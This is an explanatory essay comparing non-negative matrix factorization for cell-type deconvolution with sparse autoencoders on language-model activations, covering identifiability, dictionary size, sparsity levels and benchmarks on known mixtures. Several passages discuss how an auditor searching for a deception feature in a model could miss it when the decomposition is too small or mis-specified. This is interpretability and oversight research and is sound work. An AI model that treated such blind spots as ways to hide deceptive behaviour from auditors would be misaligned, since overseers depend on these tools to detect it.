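# Validating unsupervised decompositions without ground truth: cell-type deconvolution and neural network activations

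## What is being decomposed, and why can the answer not be looked up?

A decomposition writes each observed mixture as a weighted sum of a shared set of components. Chemists decompose spectra, biologists decompose tissue samples, and interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, decompose the vectors of numbers that pass from one layer to the next. The decomposition is unsupervised when an algorithm has to find the components from the mixtures alone. An unsupervised result is hard to check because there is usually no list of the correct components. Computational biologists met this problem in the 2000s and have since developed a range of tests for it. Interpretability researchers now face a similar problem with far more components. The problem matters for safety because an auditor who passes a model after finding no component that tracks deception is trusting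 that the decomposition would have contained one.

### The mixed signal of a tissue sample

Cells copy their active genes into RNA, so the amount of RNA from each gene shows what a cell is doing. Most measurements of patient tissue come from bulk samples, in which a laboratory extracts RNA from thousands or millions of cells together and obtains one number per gene. A solid tumour contains at least tumour cells, immune cells and supporting cells such as fibroblasts (Dai, Guo and colleagues, 2025, *A guide to transcriptomic deconvolution in cancer*), so each number combines RNA from all of them. If a gene looks twice as active in one patient's tumour as in another's, the cells may be behaving differently, or the first tumour may contain more cells of a kind that always uses that gene. *Iterative Geometric Structure Guided Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Scheme for Bulk Tissue RNA-seq* (Li,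 Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites this ambiguity as a reason to separate the signal, and adds that rare cell populations tend to disappear in the average.

The separation is called deconvolution, and it starts from a simple model. Put the measurements in a matrix X, with a row for each gene and a column for each sample. Let W hold the expression profiles, one column per cell type, and let H hold the proportions, one column per sample. Then

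X ≈ WH, or, for gene i in sample j, xᵢⱼ ≈ Σₖ wᵢₖhₖⱼ.

A gene's expression in the sample is the average of its expression in each cell type, weighted by that type's share of the sample. If a gene's expression is 40 in pure cells of type A and 10 in pure cells of type B, its expression in a sample that is three quarters A and one quarter B should be 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 10 = 32.5.

In supervised deconvolution, the analyst supplies W, usually from purified cells or single-cell measurements, and the algorithm estimates only H. With thousands of genes and a handful of cell types, this amounts to a regression with few unknowns for each sample, but the estimates depend on the reference profiles. Amblard, Bertrand and colleagues (2025) compared 20 methods in *A robust workflow to benchmark deconvolution of multi-omic data* and warn that most supervised algorithms cannot handle a cell type missing from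 the reference.

Unsupervised deconvolution estimates W and H together, from X and a chosen number of components. It can therefore find cell populations that nobody thought to include. *DECOMICS, a shiny application for unsupervised cell type deconvolution and biological interpretation* describes this advantage alongside the difficulties of choosing the number of components and identifying what each unlabeled component represents. Amblard and colleagues add that a component is likely to be a blend of several cell types, so there may be no single correct label for it.

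Biologists sometimes count the cells directly. Single-cell sequencing reads the RNA of one cell at a time, and flow cytometry counts cells using fluorescent labels. But single-cell work is too slow and expensive for routine hospital use, and according to Amblard and colleagues it does not capture all cell types with equal probability, which distorts the measured proportions. Hospitals and research groups also hold bulk measurements from thousands of past patients, along with records of how those patients fared. A tissue sample does have true cell-type proportions, and someone with enough money and fresh tissue could estimate them closely, but nobody has done this for most samples.

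### Finding profiles and proportions together

The standard tool for the unsupervised problem is non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which approximates a matrix without negative entries as the product of two smaller matrices that also have none. A method of the same kind, positive matrix factorization, came earlier, but the version that biologists took up follows Lee and Seung, in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, published in 2000. Their algorithm fills W and H with positive starting values, commonly random ones, and then alternates between two updates:

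H ← H × (WᵀX) ÷ (WᵀWH)

W ← W × (XHᵀ) ÷ (WHHᵀ)

The products inside the brackets are ordinary matrix products, while the multiplication and division outside them act entry by entry. Each entry of H is the amount of one component in one sample. The numerator measures how strongly the component's profile lines up with the measured sample, and the denominator measures how strongly it lines up with the current reconstruction from W and H. If the profile lines up more strongly with the measured sample than with the reconstruction, the ratio exceeds one and the amount grows. The amount shrinks when the reconstruction already contains too much of the component.

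If a second gene measures 10 in type A and 40 in type B, the sample with three quarters A measures 32.5 for the first gene and 17.5 for the second. An initial guess of half A and half B reconstructs the sample as 25 and 25. The ratio for type A is (40 × 32.5 + 10 × 17.5) ÷ (40 × 25 + 10 × 25) = 1.18, and for type B it is 0.82. One update multiplies the guess by these ratios, changing it from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.59 and 0.41 and reducing the squared error from 112.5 to about 46. In a full run W is also unknown, so the algorithm next adjusts the profiles in the same way, then repeats both steps.

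Because each update multiplies every entry by a non-negative factor, no entry becomes negative. At a perfect fit, all the factors equal one and the estimate stops changing. Lee and Seung proved that the updates never increase the squared error. Their proof constructs a simpler curve that equals the error at the current estimate and is never below it elsewhere. The update moves to the minimum of that curve, where the error cannot be higher than before. *Lee and Seung (2000)'s Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2025), a guide to the proof, identifies this as an instance of a general technique called majorization-minimization.

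The guarantee covers only fit, and only up to a local optimum, a solution that small changes cannot improve. Two runs from different random starts may therefore stop in different places. The scale of W and H is also undetermined, because doubling a profile and halving its amounts leaves the product WH unchanged. To read H as proportions, the analyst needs a further constraint. The usual one, described in *Deblender*, a deconvolution method from 2018, makes each column of H sum to one.

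The algorithm also does not require its components to be cell types. Devarajan (2008), in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, applied it to 5,000 gene measurements from each of 38 bone-marrow samples of leukaemia patients. With two components, the amounts clearly separated the patients with acute lymphoblastic leukaemia from those with acute myelogenous leukaemia. This result is useful, but the components tracked a diagnosis. Somebody has to judge afterwards whether a component corresponds to a cell type, a disease or a laboratory artefact.

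### Activations as sums of directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers turns every token into an activation, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Researchers can read all of these numbers exactly, but a single number seldom means anything by itself. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) decomposed the activations of a small model in which one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

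A leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as "this text is in Arabic", which the network represents as a direction in activation space. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually active together, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, arranged as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72 degrees apart, so a feature that is fully on also registers at about 0.31 along each neighbour. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. It does little harm as long as few features are active at once, and spaces with more dimensions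 have room for many more features. A space of n dimensions holds only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n.

Under this hypothesis, an activation x is a sparse sum, x ≈ Σⱼ aⱼfⱼ, where the fⱼ are feature directions and nearly all the amounts aⱼ are zero for any given token. The directions correspond to the profiles in W in the tissue model, and the amounts correspond to the proportions in H.

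The usual tool for finding the directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. It has two parts. The encoder computes a list of amounts, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

E and D are matrices, b and c are constant offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z belongs to one latent, and the matching column of D is that latent's direction. Training adjusts all these quantities to minimize

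‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

averaged over many activations. The squared term penalizes poor reconstruction. The other term is λ times the sum of the amounts, and it pushes most of them to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty and had the encoder keep only the k largest entries, a variant with the name TopK. An ordinary autoencoder squeezes its input into fewer numbers; an SAE spreads it over more, and relies on sparsity to keep the result from being trivial. As Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, stress, nobody tells it which concepts to look for.

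Given the directions, finding the best sparse set of amounts for an activation is computationally intractable in general, so the encoder E approximates the solution in one pass. Bricken and colleagues preferred the encoder partly because they worried that a stronger algorithm might extract features the network cannot access.

### Where the two problems part ways

| | Tissue deconvolution with NMF | Sparse autoencoder on a language model |
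|---|---|---|
| One mixture | Gene expression of one bulk sample | Activation for one token |
| Measurements per mixture | Thousands of genes or more | Hundreds to thousands of numbers |
| Mixtures available | Often under 100, thousands in large cohorts | Hundreds of millions to billions |
| Components | A handful to tens | Tens of thousands to millions |
| Components active in one mixture | Most of them | Tens to a few hundred |
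| Signs | Data, profiles and amounts all non-negative | Amounts non-negative; activations and directions of either sign |
| Constraint on amounts | Sum to one | Mostly zero |
| Intended meaning of a component | A cell type, which a laboratory can isolate | A feature, whose existence is a hypothesis |

The two problems differ first in the number of components. Amblard and colleagues tested the detection of rare cells on simulated tissues containing six to nine cell types. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 73,728 and 131,072 latents on two mid-sized open models, or 32 latents for every dimension of the activation. Gao and colleagues went up to 16 million on GPT-4. A biologist can look at every cell type in an afternoon, but no one can do that with 16 million latents, and other language models now do most of the labelling.

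The ratio of components to measurements matters more than the number of components. Tissue has far more genes than cell types, so once the profiles are known, the proportions can be found by regression. An SAE has more latents than the activation has dimensions, so even if the directions were known perfectly, infinitely many sets of amounts would rebuild the same vector. Researchers have to assume sparsity to single out one set, and they choose how sparse it should be. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), the public Gemma Scope 2 autoencoders come in versions with targets of roughly 10 to 20, 30 to 60 or 60 to 150 active latents per token.

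NMF profiles can only add, so one component can never cancel another's errors, whereas SAE directions can oppose each other, which gives a poor set of latents more ways to add up to a good total. (Some layers produce no negative outputs, and researchers have applied NMF to those directly.) Data is easier to get in the neural case. Collecting patient samples takes biologists years, but a language model produces a new activation for every token it processes, and Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion of them.

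The most basic difference, shown in the last row of the table, is whether a correct answer is known to exist. Cell types are partly a matter of convention, and tumour cells in particular shade from one state into another, but a laboratory can isolate a T cell and study it. Features in a neural network are less well defined. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature (any function of the input, any property that humans understand, or any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron) and did not commit to one. Bricken and colleagues left open whether networks consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, though they took the recurrence of similar features in separately trained models as evidence for the former. A tissue sample therefore has a true composition, even if it is expensive to measure, but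 it remains uncertain whether a network has a true decomposition of the expected form, even though every activation and weight can be inspected.

### Four claims that need separate evidence

Saying that a decomposition works can mean that the reconstruction is good, that the components are the right ones, that their amounts are right, or that the network uses them. Researchers routinely measure reconstruction quality because they can do so without ground truth. The usual score is explained variance, the share of variation in the data that the reconstruction reproduces.

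Even this score depends on how it is measured. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the output of their largest SAE, the model kept 98.2% of its predictive performance on a scale where zero means deleting the activations. But deleting them does so much damage that almost any substitute scores well. On a measure they considered more natural, the altered model predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

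Components can reconstruct the data well and still be wrong. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case, an autoencoder with unlimited latents, only one of which is active at a time. It can assign a latent to every point in the space and reconstruct everything perfectly without discovering any structure. Realistic dictionaries can fail in a similar way. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 directions they chose, some much more common than others. Three of the four SAE designs they trained explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions. NMF can fail in the same way, since different pairs of W and H can fit the data equally well.

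A decomposition can find the right components and still get their amounts wrong. Suppose an activation consists of a single feature of size a, and the SAE has learned its direction, of length one, exactly. If the SAE estimates the size as z, the loss is (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = a − λ/2. With λ = 2, a feature of size 10 comes out as 9. The reconstruction misses only 1% of the squared length, yet the amount is 10% too low, and a feature of size 1 disappears entirely. Gao and colleagues gave this shrinkage as one reason for abandoning the penalty. RNA-based deconvolution can also get amounts wrong, because it estimates each cell type's share of the RNA rather than its share of the cells. A cell type whose cells carry three times as much RNA as their neighbours will look more common than it is, however well WH fits X. Amblard and colleagues looked for this distortion in their data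 and found little sign that it mattered there, but it could still matter in other tissues.

Whether a network uses a component is a question with no close parallel in tissue. Any cell present in a tissue sample contributes RNA, but an activation can carry information that no later layer uses. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that an SAE, which is trained only on activations, could in theory learn the structure of the training text and nothing about how the network works. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, uses sentiment as an example. A latent may predict a text's sentiment, allow a researcher to steer it, or contribute to how the model itself determines it, and each of these needs its own test. The survey also treats interpretability as a separate question. A label that fits a latent well is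 evidence for the label, but the latent may still mix several features or play no part in the network's computation.

An auditor needs more than the first of the four claims. The components must be right to show whether a dangerous property is present, and the amounts must also be right to show how strongly it is present. A finding about what drives the model's behaviour requires that the network use the components.

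### How one might check

Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric to measure the quality of an SAE, as test loss does for models elsewhere in machine learning, but found nothing satisfactory. Biologists also lack such a metric for deconvolution and use several partial checks.

The most direct check is a known mixture, in which researchers combine pure ingredients in recorded proportions, in a test tube or on a computer, and see whether the method recovers those proportions. For neural networks, they can build synthetic activations from directions they have chosen. A spike-in adds a known quantity of a known ingredient to an otherwise unknown sample, which tests recovery against a realistic background. The closest equivalent in a language model is a planted behaviour, which researchers deliberately train into it. Researchers can also measure the same quantity another way, for example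 by using flow cytometry to count the cells whose proportions an algorithm has inferred. Comparing results across random starts, datasets or methods shows whether a component depends on accidents of one analysis, though several methods can be wrong in the same way. Negative controls run the whole procedure on data or models that lack the claimed structure, to check whether it still appears to succeed. Experiments change a component and test whether the predicted effect follows, which gives the most direct evidence of these checks on whether the network uses what the decomposition has found.

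## Do the data determine one decomposition?

An algorithm can reliably find the right components only if the data and the algorithm's assumptions together rule out the wrong ones. The decomposition is then identifiable, meaning that any other decomposition that fits equally well has the same components, apart from their order and scale. If the decomposition is not identifiable, running the algorithm longer will not determine which components are right.

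### Two cell types and two genes

Suppose pure cells of type A have the expression profile (4, 1), or 4 units of RNA from gene 1 and 1 unit from gene 2, and pure cells of type B have the profile (1, 4). One sample is 60% A and 40% B, and another is 40% A and 60% B. The measurements are

0.6 × (4, 1) + 0.4 × (1, 4) = (2.8, 2.2)

0.4 × (4, 1) + 0.6 × (1, 4) = (2.2, 2.8)

An analyst who sees only these measurements could just as well propose the profiles (3, 2) and (2, 3), with proportions of 80/20 and 20/80:

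0.8 × (3, 2) + 0.2 × (2, 3) = (2.8, 2.2)

0.2 × (3, 2) + 0.8 × (2, 3) = (2.2, 2.8)

Both accounts explain 100% of the variance. The second makes the cell types look more alike than they are and the samples look purer.

The amounts of gene 1 and gene 2 always add up to 5 in this example, so all the points lie on one line, and the amount of gene 1 gives the position along it. The samples are at 2.8 and 2.2. A mixture always lies between the profiles it combines, so the profile of A can be anywhere from 2.8 to 5, where gene 2 reaches zero, and the profile of B anywhere from 0 to 2.2. Depending on which profiles we choose, the first sample is anything from 21% to 100% type A.

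Adding a pure sample of type A, which measures (4, 1), rules out the profiles (3, 2) and (2, 3), because no mixture of them contains more than 3 units of gene 1. But (5, 0) and (0, 5) still fit all the samples. With those profiles, the pure sample is 80% A, and the original samples are 56/44 and 44/56. Even if we also add a pure sample of type B, the first sample's share of A could be anywhere from 45% to 70%. Pure samples limit how close together the profiles can be, but the profiles can still move apart until each reaches zero for one gene.

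Marker genes, which only one cell type expresses, prevent the outward movement. If the true profiles had been (5, 0) and (0, 5), both genes would be markers, and a profile any further out would need negative expression. Markers alone don't prevent the inward movement, since mixtures of (5, 0) and (0, 5) can look identical to mixtures of (4, 1) and (1, 4). If each cell type has both a marker gene and a pure sample, only one decomposition is possible. Gillis and Rajkó (2022), in *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, state that this is the exact requirement for two components.

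An analyst who already knows which genes are markers doesn't need pure samples. Forcing gene 2 to zero in A and gene 1 to zero in B leaves (5, 0) and (0, 5) as the only solution. But if the true profiles are (4, 1) and (1, 4), that solution is wrong because the assumption that made it unique is false.

### When is a non-negative factorization unique?

Donoho and Stodden, in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, describe the general problem geometrically. Each sample is a point in a space with one axis per gene. Each profile is an arrow from the origin, and the non-negative combinations of the profiles fill a cone. For NMF, this cone must contain all the samples and stay within the region where no gene has negative expression. The factorization is unique if only one cone with the chosen number of arrows meets both conditions.

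Their theorem covers collections of images built from parts that can each take several positions. The factorization is unique if each part in each position has a pixel that is nonzero only when that part is in that position, and if the collection contains every combination of positions. These pixels correspond to marker genes. Pure samples are unnecessary because, for each part and position, the full set of combinations includes many images in which the part is somewhere else.

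To test this, Donoho and Stodden drew 256 images of a stick figure with a fixed torso and four limbs, each in one of four positions. Lee and Seung's algorithm recovered all 16 limb positions, but several of them included traces of the torso. The torso violates the theorem's conditions because it never varies. Every image shows each limb in exactly one position, so attaching the torso to all four positions of one limb reproduces the images just as well as a separate torso would. Similarly, when a cell type makes up a constant share of every tissue sample, its profile can be added to those of other cell types without worsening the fit.

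A factor is separable when it contains an unmixed example of every component, such as a pure sample or a marker gene. The factorization is unique if both the profiles and the proportions are separable, but Gillis and Rajkó note that most data sets do not meet this condition. They also describe a weaker one, the sufficiently scattered condition. With three cell types, each sample is a point in a triangle, positioned by its proportions, and a pure sample would sit at a corner. The outline of the samples must enclose the circle that just touches all three sides, and a further requirement excludes certain symmetric cases. The factorization is unique if the proportions meet this condition and the profiles meet the corresponding one.

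For example, let every sample contain two of three cell types in proportions of 80/20, and let every gene be active in two of the three types at strengths of 4 and 1, with all the possible arrangements present. No sample is pure, no gene is a marker, and no measurement is zero, yet only one factorization with three components fits. (Donoho and Stodden had argued that data without zeros always allow several. That is true for two components, but not for three.)

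*Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018), a tutorial, argues that the weaker condition is likely to hold in many applications, because the region that the data must enclose shrinks quickly as the number of components grows. Tissue is still a difficult case. According to Gillis and Rajkó, a factorization can be unique only if, for any two cell types, some sample contains the first without the second and some gene is active in the first but silent in the second. Otherwise an algorithm can shift a little of one profile into another without making anything negative. Most tumours contain at least a few cells of every common type, so plain NMF will usually allow a range of solutions.

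Minimum-volume NMF chooses the profiles in that range that span the smallest region containing the data. In the two-gene example with both pure samples, the shortest segment that contains the data runs from (1, 4) to (4, 1), so the method finds the true profiles without marker genes. Given only the two original mixtures, it would return those mixtures as the pure profiles.

The rule therefore needs a condition only on the samples. According to *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (Barbarino, Gillis and Saha, 2025), it identifies the profiles in noiseless data if the proportions are sufficiently scattered. With six cell types, this requires each type to be missing from at least five samples. However small the noise, the rule gives an answer far from the truth on some data sets that meet this condition. Barbarino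 and colleagues proved that the error is bounded if the samples extend further toward the corners, where a sample contains only one cell type, but the maximum noise their theorem allows falls steeply as the number of components grows.

### More components than dimensions

No non-negativity constraint limits an SAE's directions, and even the correct directions don't determine how active each feature is. If the five features in the pentagon of Elhage and colleagues are numbered in order, features 1 and 3 active together at strength 1 produce the same activation vector as feature 2 alone at strength 0.62. When features 1 and 3 are the ones active, the sparsity penalty is still lower for the incorrect explanation, because it uses one feature instead of two.

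Sparsity makes the decomposition unique if few enough features are active. Suppose at most k are active at once. Two different decompositions of the same activation then involve at most 2k directions, and subtracting one from the other gives a nontrivial combination of those directions that equals zero. If every set of 2k directions is linearly independent, no such combination exists, so the decomposition is unique. In the pentagon, any two directions are independent but no three are, so uniqueness is guaranteed for only one active feature at a time. For an activation with 768 numbers, uniqueness could in principle be guaranteed for up to 384 active features.

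This argument assumes the directions are known. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) extends it to unknown directions, showing that under the same condition, enough samples determine both the directions and the amounts. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) describes one guarantee that needs k times the square of the number of ways to choose k components out of r. For 4,096 components with 40 active, that is more than 10¹⁹⁴ samples. If the active components are random and there are only as many directions as dimensions, roughly r log r samples are enough, or about 34,000. Much of the difference comes from the assumptions about which components appear together.

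*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) considers a setting meant to represent language models, in which the number of features is unknown and may exceed the number of dimensions. It assumes that each activation contains only a small, fixed number of features, that a feature is reasonably strong when present, that the directions are nearly perpendicular, and that there are at least as many activations as features. Features must also rarely coincide. Among the activations that contain one feature, the share that also contain any particular other feature must be well below 1/√n, where n is the number of features. The paper proves that any other decomposition that meets these conditions has approximately the same directions, or splits some of them into finer ones.

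The last assumption is the least plausible for language. In a simulation with 256 features, Chen and colleagues found that recovery dropped sharply as the overlap approached 1/√256, or one in sixteen. With a million features the limit would be one in a thousand, yet a feature for French cities would nearly always occur together with a feature for place names. If a model's training text almost always presents deception as part of a story, the same limit applies to separating a feature for deception from one for fiction.

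In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) studied whether two SAEs trained independently on unlimited data would agree. They proved that, for some dictionaries, two encoders that share the dictionary can reconstruct equally well while activating different latents. They then proved that the two SAEs' directions and amounts nearly agree under four conditions. Reconstruction error must be low on almost every input, directions that occur together must be close to perpendicular, the latents must appear in sufficiently varied combinations, and their amounts must vary. The classical version of the perpendicularity condition covers every possible combination of latents, which nobody could check. Nelson and colleagues require it only for combinations that the data produce, so researchers can estimate how well a trained SAE satisfies it.

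Their experiments suggest that real activations do not yet meet the first condition. On artificial data, their most elaborate design cut the error to 0.001. On a small language model, Pythia-160M, the same design still had an error of about 0.15 on activations scaled to length one, and separately trained copies differed substantially. Even if the copies had matched, that would not show that their decomposition was correct.

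Theorems about recovering the true features need stronger assumptions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows that a simplified SAE recovers all the true features as the chance of any feature being active approaches zero, if no two feature directions have a positive inner product. At most 2n directions in n dimensions can meet this condition, far fewer than the 32 latents per dimension that Korznikov and colleagues trained. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) also consider very sparse features but let the encoder and decoder differ. They show that when there are more latents than true features, the conditions for a perfect fit don't determine every quantity, and some solutions that fit perfectly contain none of the true directions.

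All of these results depend on the assumption that an activation is a sum of feature directions. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, derive this for networks trained to classify, but only if the layer has at least as many dimensions as the labels depend on. In their test, where the labels depended on eight dimensions, a nonlinear encoder beat a linear one when the network's representation had fewer than eight, and both reached almost zero loss when it had eight or more. Below the threshold, the best representation is generally not a linear function of the underlying variables, so the assumption behind an SAE would not hold.

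### How many components?

The analyst has to choose the number of components before NMF can start, and the fit cannot settle the choice by itself, because an extra component never makes the best possible fit worse. A common approach is to plot the remaining error against the number of components and look for a bend. Gaujoux and Seoighe (2010), in *A flexible R package for nonnegative matrix factorization*, describe this method along with a stricter one, which compares the curve with the curve for randomized data. Suppose the error falls from 100 to 40 to 15 to 13 as components are added, while each extra component removes about 3 units from the randomized data. The third component removes 25 units and earns its place. The fourth removes 2, less than it would from noise. (Many biologists choose the number by how well repeated runs agree.)

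A bend in the curve shows how many independent patterns of variation the samples contain, which may differ from the number of cell types. If two types always occur in the same ratio, one blended profile fits as well as two separate ones. The curve then correctly indicates one component for both, and no analysis of those samples alone can separate them.

For SAEs the corresponding choice is the width of the dictionary, and the curve is less useful for making it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, doubling the width each time from 768 latents to 98,304. The error fell from 2.72 to 1.14. Each doubling removed between 6% and 18% of the remaining error, and the returns diminished gradually, with no obvious place to stop.

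Wider dictionaries also contain different components. In feature splitting, a broad latent in a small SAE is replaced by several narrower ones in a larger SAE. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. If splitting were the only difference, width would only set the level of detail, and analysts could choose the level they needed.

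Leask and colleagues tested that idea by moving latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some latents duplicated what the small SAE already represented. Others improved its reconstruction, which showed that it had been missing information. By their similarity threshold, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no counterpart in the SAE half its size. If an auditor searches a small SAE for a dangerous property and finds nothing, the SAE may therefore just be too small to include it.

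A larger dictionary can fuse features as well as split them. For example, a network might represent three colours and three shapes as six perpendicular directions. A small SAE could learn those six directions, but a larger one could instead learn nine latents, one for each coloured shape, and reconstruct every input just as well. For a blue square with both features at strength 1, the separate blue and square latents have amounts that add up to 2, while a single blue-square latent has an amount of √2, or about 1.41. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the fused version, even though it has more components and the network represents colour and shape separately.

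To look for fusion in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 latent directions of the first. The second SAE described each direction using about four of its 2,304 components. For example, it split a latent for Albert Einstein into components for science, famous people, Germany and others. A language model given only the descriptions of a latent's components picked the correct latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The components explained 55% of the variance in the directions, so the decomposition is real but incomplete. It also doesn't show whether GPT-2 uses the Einstein direction as a unit, because a network could use a direction as a whole even if that direction resembles a sum of others.

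Leask and colleagues conclude that SAEs do not find canonical units, meaning a set of features that is unique, complete and impossible to divide further. They studied only two language models and no very large SAEs, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist. They advise trying several SAE widths and choosing one to suit the task. This is reasonable for steering a model, where researchers can check the result directly, but it gives less guidance to an auditor, who does not know beforehand which width would reveal a problem.

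If a feature is a curve, there may also be no correct number of features, because the curve can be cut equally well into ten pieces or a hundred. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes reports that models represent days and months on circles, and that a counting task produces a curve that SAE latents break into pieces. The survey adds that some researchers dispute the claim about circles, because correlated one-dimensional features squeezed into a layer can produce the same shape.

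### How many active at once?

Researchers have usually treated the number of active latents per token as a trade-off, in which fewer latents make the result easier to read and more improve the reconstruction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that there is a correct number and that using any other produces incorrect features.

Their smallest test had five features at right angles, with two active on average. The fifth tended to appear alongside each of the others. An SAE allowed two active latents on average learned all five features exactly. The researchers then started another SAE from this correct solution but allowed it only 1.8 active latents on average. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each came to include some of the fifth. When the fifth feature tended to be absent when the others were present, those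 latents included a negative amount of it.

For example, suppose feature A appears alone half the time and with feature B the other half, and only one latent may be active at a time. A dictionary containing the true features, A and B, misses one of them whenever both appear. If the dictionary instead contains A and a blend of A and B, it reconstructs everything perfectly, so it scores better on the training objective even though it is wrong.

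The same thing happened in a larger test with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. With only five active latents allowed, the trained SAE had an error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features had an error of 4.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that when too few active latents are allowed, the correct dictionary is not a local optimum. Anyone who ranks SAEs by reconstruction at a fixed number of active latents that is too low would therefore reject a perfect SAE. An auditor could also be misled, because a latent for deception might contain a negative amount of some topic that seldom accompanies deception in the training text, and so respond weakly to deception on that topic.

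Allowing too many active latents also caused mixing, although many latents in the 50-feature test remained correct. Lamsiyah and colleagues report worse damage in another synthetic experiment, where a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of the features with 20 active latents but 23.4% with 50.

Nobody knows the true number of active features for a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for indirect evidence of it. Latents that absorb the same features should point in more similar directions, and in the 50-feature test the average similarity between latents was lowest at the true number, 11. In SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, similarity rose sharply below about 200 active latents. Performance on more than 100 tasks that tested whether a few latents could pick out a known concept also peaked near 200. Many public SAEs use fewer than 100 active latents.

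Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that this evidence is better at ruling out values that are too low than at finding the right one, because some similarity curves are nearly flat over a wide range. There may also be no single right value. At 750 active latents on Gemma-2-2b, some latents seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed, which suggests that the same value can be too high for some features and too low for others.

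## How well do deconvolution methods recover mixtures of known composition?

The conditions for a unique decomposition are hard to check on real tissue, so biologists also test their methods on known mixtures. The methods do very well when the ingredients are as different as liver and brain, but much worse when the ingredients are closely related cell types in realistic proportions.

### Early mixtures of distinct tissues

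One early data set, which several later studies reused, came from the liver, brain and lung of a single rat. According to *A sequential Monte Carlo approach to gene expression deconvolution*, it contains 11 mixtures in different proportions, each measured three times, and nine measurements of the pure tissues. Estimates from three methods tested in that paper, one of them a form of NMF, had a correlation of about 0.99 with the true proportions. In *Deconvolution of Blood Microarray Data Identifies Cellular Activation Patterns*, Abbas, Wolslegel and colleagues (2009) mixed cell lines derived from immune cells, which are more alike than the rat tissues, and also reported accurate estimates.

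In *Optimal Deconvolution of Transcriptional Profiling Data Using Quadratic Programming*, Gong, Hartmann and colleagues (2011) tested a supervised method on RNA from human blood and breast tissue, mixed in ratios of 1:2 and 2:1. The correlation between estimated and true proportions was above 0.99. It nearly always stayed above 0.99 when they reduced the reference profiles to a random 100 or 200 of the 1,320 measurements that differed between the two tissues. It also stayed above 0.99 when they changed the expression values of 15% of the genes in the profiles by a factor of two.

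Gong and colleagues present this as evidence that the method is robust, but it also shows that the test is easy. Blood and breast tissue differ in so many genes that a method can succeed with a poor reference, and with only two tissues there is just one proportion to estimate per sample. Mixtures like these could show that RNA signals add up roughly as the model X ≈ WH assumes and that an algorithm can undo the addition, but not whether it can detect rare cells or separate similar ones.

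### The DREAM Challenge

*Community assessment of methods to deconvolve cellular composition from bulk gene expression* (White, de Reyniès and colleagues, 2024) describes a much harder test. It was a DREAM Challenge, an open competition in computational biology, in which teams estimated the immune and supporting cells in artificial tumour samples. The organizers compared 28 methods, six already published and 22 from the competing teams. They restricted the challenge to supervised methods because cancer researchers use those most.

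The organizers obtained immune cells from healthy donors, and cancer cells and supporting cells from cell lines. They extracted the RNA, combined it in set proportions and sequenced 96 in vitro mixtures. They also sequenced the pure ingredients and added up the profiles on a computer to make 140 in silico mixtures. Some mixtures had proportions like those of real tumours, while others ranged more widely. The wider-ranging in vitro mixtures had a large share of one cell type and none of a closely related type, which would expose a method that confused the two.

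Teams could train on public profiles of pure cells, but not on the profiles of the cells in the test mixtures. They submitted software, which the organizers ran on the hidden data. Each team could submit three times and received its scores between submissions, so White and colleagues based most of their analysis on first submissions, made before teams could use their scores to tune their methods.

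The score was the correlation between estimated and true proportions across samples, calculated for each cell type and then averaged. On eight broad cell types, such as B cells and fibroblasts, the median score was 0.75, though a quarter of the methods scored below 0.43. On 14 narrower types, the median was 0.61. The narrower types included naive and memory T cells, which differ in whether they have already encountered their target. A correlation of 0.61 means a straight-line fit to the estimates accounts for about 37% of the variation in the true proportions.

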